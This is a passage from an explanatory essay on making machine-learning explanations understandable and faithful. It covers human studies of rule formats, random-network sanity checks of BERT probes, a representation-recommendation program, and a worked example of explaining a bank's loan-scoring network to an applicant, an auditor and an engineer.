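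Wilkenfeld says that the choice of language doesn't matter much if the language is expressive enough and the data are rich enough. That is true of large bodies of data, but not of the short explanations that a bank would give. Elsewhere in the paper he gives a better answer, which is to count only compression that a person could use. A computer might shorten a proof by noting where similar symbols occur in a row, but this would not help a person reconstruct it. So the best explanation is the smallest one that its reader can expand, which is close to Barbiero and colleagues' definition. This view also supports the stronger claim that representation and background knowledge affect understanding itself, since on Wilkenfeld's account understanding consists in being able to rebuild more from less.

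### What people do with different formats

Description length treats every bit alike, but people find some kinds of complexity harder than others. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured this with rules for recommending food or medicine to imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. One rule might be that if it is rainy and the alien is grumpy, it wants dairy products or vegetables. People had to predict a recommendation, check one, or work out whether changing one fact would make a recommendation right or wrong. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of the 367 who passed the practice questions. These are the average effects on the time people took to answer correctly:

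| Change to the rules | Extra time |
|---|---|
| One more newly defined concept | About 6 seconds |
| One more item in each recommendation | About 2 seconds |
| One more line | About 1 second |
| One more repetition of a condition | 1 to 2 seconds, which could be chance |

Going from one new concept to five therefore added more than 20 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added about nine.

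People were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had a name and a separate definition than when the rules spelled it out each time. This is surprising because names are supposed to save effort. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. Another reason is probably that each named concept appeared only twice, so readers had little chance to recover the time they spent learning it. Names might have helped if the concepts had appeared many more times.

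None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told people to put accuracy before speed, so people took longer when the task was difficult. This fits the weaker claim that presentation changes only the effort required. But the alien scenario made the task almost mechanical, since readers could find everything they needed on the screen. People were significantly less accurate when asked about the effect of a change than when asked to make a prediction, so a reader who can predict a system's decision may still not know what would alter it.

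People do much worse when they have to consider everything a set of rules allows. In *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), 62 people checked rules for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. Each person saw 30 starting positions, each with a rule that limited what the blue team could do. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win, some of those plans could lose, or no plan could obey it.

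The rules came in three formats: a logical formula, indented English text and a decision tree. The formulas used signal temporal logic, a notation for what must be true at particular times. Here is part of a formula from an earlier paper, which Siu and colleagues quote as a simple example, with a translation:

```
G[470,491](z < 1.69)

At every moment from 470 to 491, z is less than 1.69.
```

The average score was 45%, and the format made no significant difference. Guessing at random among the three possible answers would have scored about 33%, but answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the rules were valid. People leaned towards that answer, so they did well on the valid rules and badly on those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. For example, if a rule requires a robot to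 bring back the flag within 20 moves, it is easy to imagine a plan that does so safely and overlook one that takes the robot past an opponent.

People liked the text best but did no better with it. The 13 who knew formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such notation, were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called such rules interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on anyone other than the authors.

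These results are good evidence against trusting a format just because it is readable or popular, but weaker evidence that presentation makes no difference. With 62 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. More importantly, the text replaced symbols with words but left the reader with the same task of imagining every possible plan. By Hunt's criterion, it is close to a notational variant, like writing V for 5. Turning percentages into counts saves the reader some calculation, and a drawing of a losing plan would likewise have saved some searching. Siu and colleagues recommend testing a similar idea, showing the rules alongside examples of what the robots might do.

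Studies from 2026 also don't justify assuming that presentation improves understanding. Nguyen and colleagues' students were about as accurate overall with meaningless variable names as with meaningful ones, and Press and Golubev did not test whether the explanations that chess players preferred improved their play. Presentation may still clearly help in particular settings. Lage and colleagues cite a 2011 study of credit scoring in which people preferred decision tables to other formats and were also more accurate with them.

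### Convincing explanations of random networks

An explanation can suit its reader perfectly and still be false. In a 2015 study of software that advises doctors, cited by Lage and colleagues, very detailed explanations increased people's trust but made them rely on the software too much. Readers usually can't detect an unfaithful explanation, because they don't know what the system does.

One way to catch such explanations is to apply the same method to a system that has nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis, which found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. A scan covers so many places that some will match the photographs by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

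*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar experiment with BERT, an older language model from Google. Researchers often study such models with a probe, a simple program trained to predict some property of a text from a network's internal values. In this experiment, the researchers used 1,000 sentences from film reviews and trained probes to predict whether each was favourable. The probes did much better than chance at every layer of BERT, which would normally suggest that BERT had learned to represent favourable and unfavourable opinions. The researchers then trained probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A statistical test could not distinguish the real BERT from the random copies at any layer.

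A random network can give this result because it scrambles the words of a sentence without erasing them. A review containing "awful" still produces different values from one containing "wonderful", and the probe learns which values go with which opinion. The probe's success shows that the information is there, but not that the network learned anything about opinions or uses that information.

To run the statistical test, researchers count the random networks that score at least as well as the real one, add 1, and divide by the total number of random networks plus 1. If seven of 100 random networks do as well, the result is 8/101, or about 8%, which is above the usual limit of 5%. If none do, it is about 1%. Some findings pass this test, such as that BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random copies when the probes had to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs.

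An explanation may pass this test by fitting a trained network better than a random one and still be wrong. Several incompatible explanations may also pass, as with the small networks that computed "exclusive or". The researchers therefore propose treating an explanation as a simpler model used to answer a chosen set of questions about the system. Its error is the average difference between its answers and the system's, so someone has to decide which questions matter before measuring faithfulness. For example, a model that correctly reproduces 95% of a bank's past decisions may be useless for predicting what would happen if an applicant's income changed.

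The researchers do not intend this measure for studying what people understand, so a bank has to test separately whether an explanation gives the right answers and whether the reader can get those answers from it.

### Matching a representation to a problem and a person

Stockdill (2022), in *Automating representation change across domains for reasoning*, describes a program that recommends a representation for a given problem and user. A recurring example is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, which is *n*(*n* + 1)/2. One can prove this with algebra or see it in an arrangement of dots:

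```
* o o o o
* * o o o
* * * o o
* * * * o
```

The stars show 1 + 2 + 3 + 4. The circles make a second triangle of the same size, and together the two triangles fill a rectangle of 4 × 5 = 20, so the sum is half of 20, or 10.

The program chooses between such representations in several steps:

1. A person whom Stockdill calls an analyst lists what the problem contains, such as numbers, addition and an equals sign, and how important each part is.
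2. An analyst describes each available kind of representation in the same way. Dot diagrams, for example, contain dots, rectangles and ways of stacking rows.
3. The program links parts that do the same job, such as numbers with groups of dots, or adding with stacking. Analysts supply some of the links and the program suggests others.
4. From the links, it calculates how well each representation can express the important parts of the problem.
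5. It estimates how much mental effort each representation would demand of this user, based on a test of the user's strengths.
6. It combines the two results and makes a recommendation.

Each link has a strength that depends on how much more likely one part is when the other is present:

strength = (P(*b* | *a*) − P(*b*)) / (1 − P(*b*))

In one of Stockdill's illustrations, dot arrangements have a 90% chance of appearing, which rises to 99% if numbers are present. The strength is then (0.99 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.90) = 0.9. A strength of 1 would mean that dot arrangements always appear when numbers do, and 0 would mean that the presence of numbers makes no difference.

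The links don't guarantee that the program will find what makes a representation useful. When it used them to predict what a dot diagram for this sum would contain, it correctly included dots, a rectangle and stacking, but it left out the triangle, which the proof depends on, and included four irrelevant ways of cutting the diagram. Stockdill also compared the program's recommendations with experts' judgements. This is a sensible first test, but agreement with experts wouldn't prove that learners do better with the representation the experts recommend.

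Considering both the content and the user's effort also helps when explaining machine learning. But a short explanation of a large network can't include everything the network does, whereas the algebra and the dots can each show the whole argument. The bank therefore also has to test whether the explanation is faithful to the network.

### Explaining a loan system to three people

Gambhir and colleagues advise people to decide in advance what they will do with an explanation, so that they don't just look for confirmation of what they expect. For the bank, this means starting with a question that each reader needs to answer. Suppose that its network gives every applicant a score and that the bank approves scores of 60 or more. It has three explanatory models. One is a points table:

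| | Points |
|---|---|
| Everyone starts with | 50 |
| Each $100 of monthly income | +1 |
| Each $100 of monthly debt payments | −2 |
| Each missed payment in the past year | −15 |
| Living in the north of the city | −6 |

Another is a decision tree:

```
Missed a payment in the past year?
  yes: refuse
  no:  Self-employed and living in the north?
         yes: refuse
         no:  Debt payments above 35% of income?
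                yes: refuse
                no:  approve
```

The last is a map of the network itself. It lists groups of units, what each group seems to respond to, and how scores should change if someone switches the group off.

The points table and the tree each agree with the network on 92% of past applications, so overall agreement can't decide between them. Here is how each model answers the readers' questions:

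| Question | Points table | Decision tree | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Applicant:** How low must my debt payments be? | $1,000 a month | $1,050 a month | No answer |
| **Auditor:** Who loses by living in the north? | Everyone there, by 6 points | Self-employed people | Self-employed people, through one group of units |
| **Engineer:** What should I change in the network? | No answer | No answer | That group of units |

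The applicant has a salaried job, lives in the south, earns $3,000 a month, pays $1,200 a month on debts and has missed no payments. The points table gives her 50 + 30 − 24 = 56. She needs four more points, so she would have to cut her monthly debt payments by $200, to $1,000. The tree limits those payments to 35% of her income, or $1,050. The bank can check which figure is right by running her application through the network again with each one. Suppose that she scores 59 with payments of $1,050 and 60 with payments of $1,000. The bank would then refuse her again if she followed the tree and paid off only enough debt to reach $1,050.

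The points table is the better choice for her, and she needs only arithmetic to use it. With the table, she can work out that a pay rise of $400 would do instead of the $1,000, because both are worth four points. She couldn't work this out if the bank told her only "$1,000", although that answer is shorter and just as accurate. Asking her about the pay rise is a good test of whether she understands the table, provided that the bank also checks the answer against the network.

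The points table is misleading for the auditor's question of whether the network treats people in the north unfairly. Räz (2022), in *ML Interpretability*, points out that linear models, such as a points table, are easy to understand because each input makes a separate contribution. The same change in an input has the same effect for everybody, so the table can't show that living in the north matters only for some people. A tree can show this because it sorts people into groups.

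To check, the auditor asks the bank to rescore all the applications from the north with only the address changed. Suppose self-employed people gain 24 points and others gain nothing. If a quarter of the applicants are self-employed, the average gain is 6, so the table's figure is right on average but wrong for every applicant. The tree identifies the right group but exaggerates, since a self-employed northerner with a very high income might reach 60 despite losing 24 points. To use the tree and this check, the auditor has to understand what it means to change one fact and keep the others the same, but doesn't need to know how a neural network works. The result also means the bank should not give the points table to applicants from the north, however well it worked for the woman in the south.

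The engineer has to remove the penalty without changing other people's scores. Only the map can help, because the points table and the tree describe the network's decisions but not its parts. Suppose the map labels a group of 30 units "self-employed in the north" and predicts that switching them off will restore those applicants' 24 points and change nobody else's score by more than one. The label is no evidence that the prediction is true, so the engineer has to test it by switching the units off and rescoring applications that the map's makers did not use.

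It is also worth running the method that produced the map on copies of the network with random weights. If the method finds equally convincing groups there, there is little reason to trust the rest of the map until someone has tested it in the same way. If switching off a different group of units also removes the penalty, the engineer can use either group for the repair, but can't tell the auditor that the penalty comes from only one of them.
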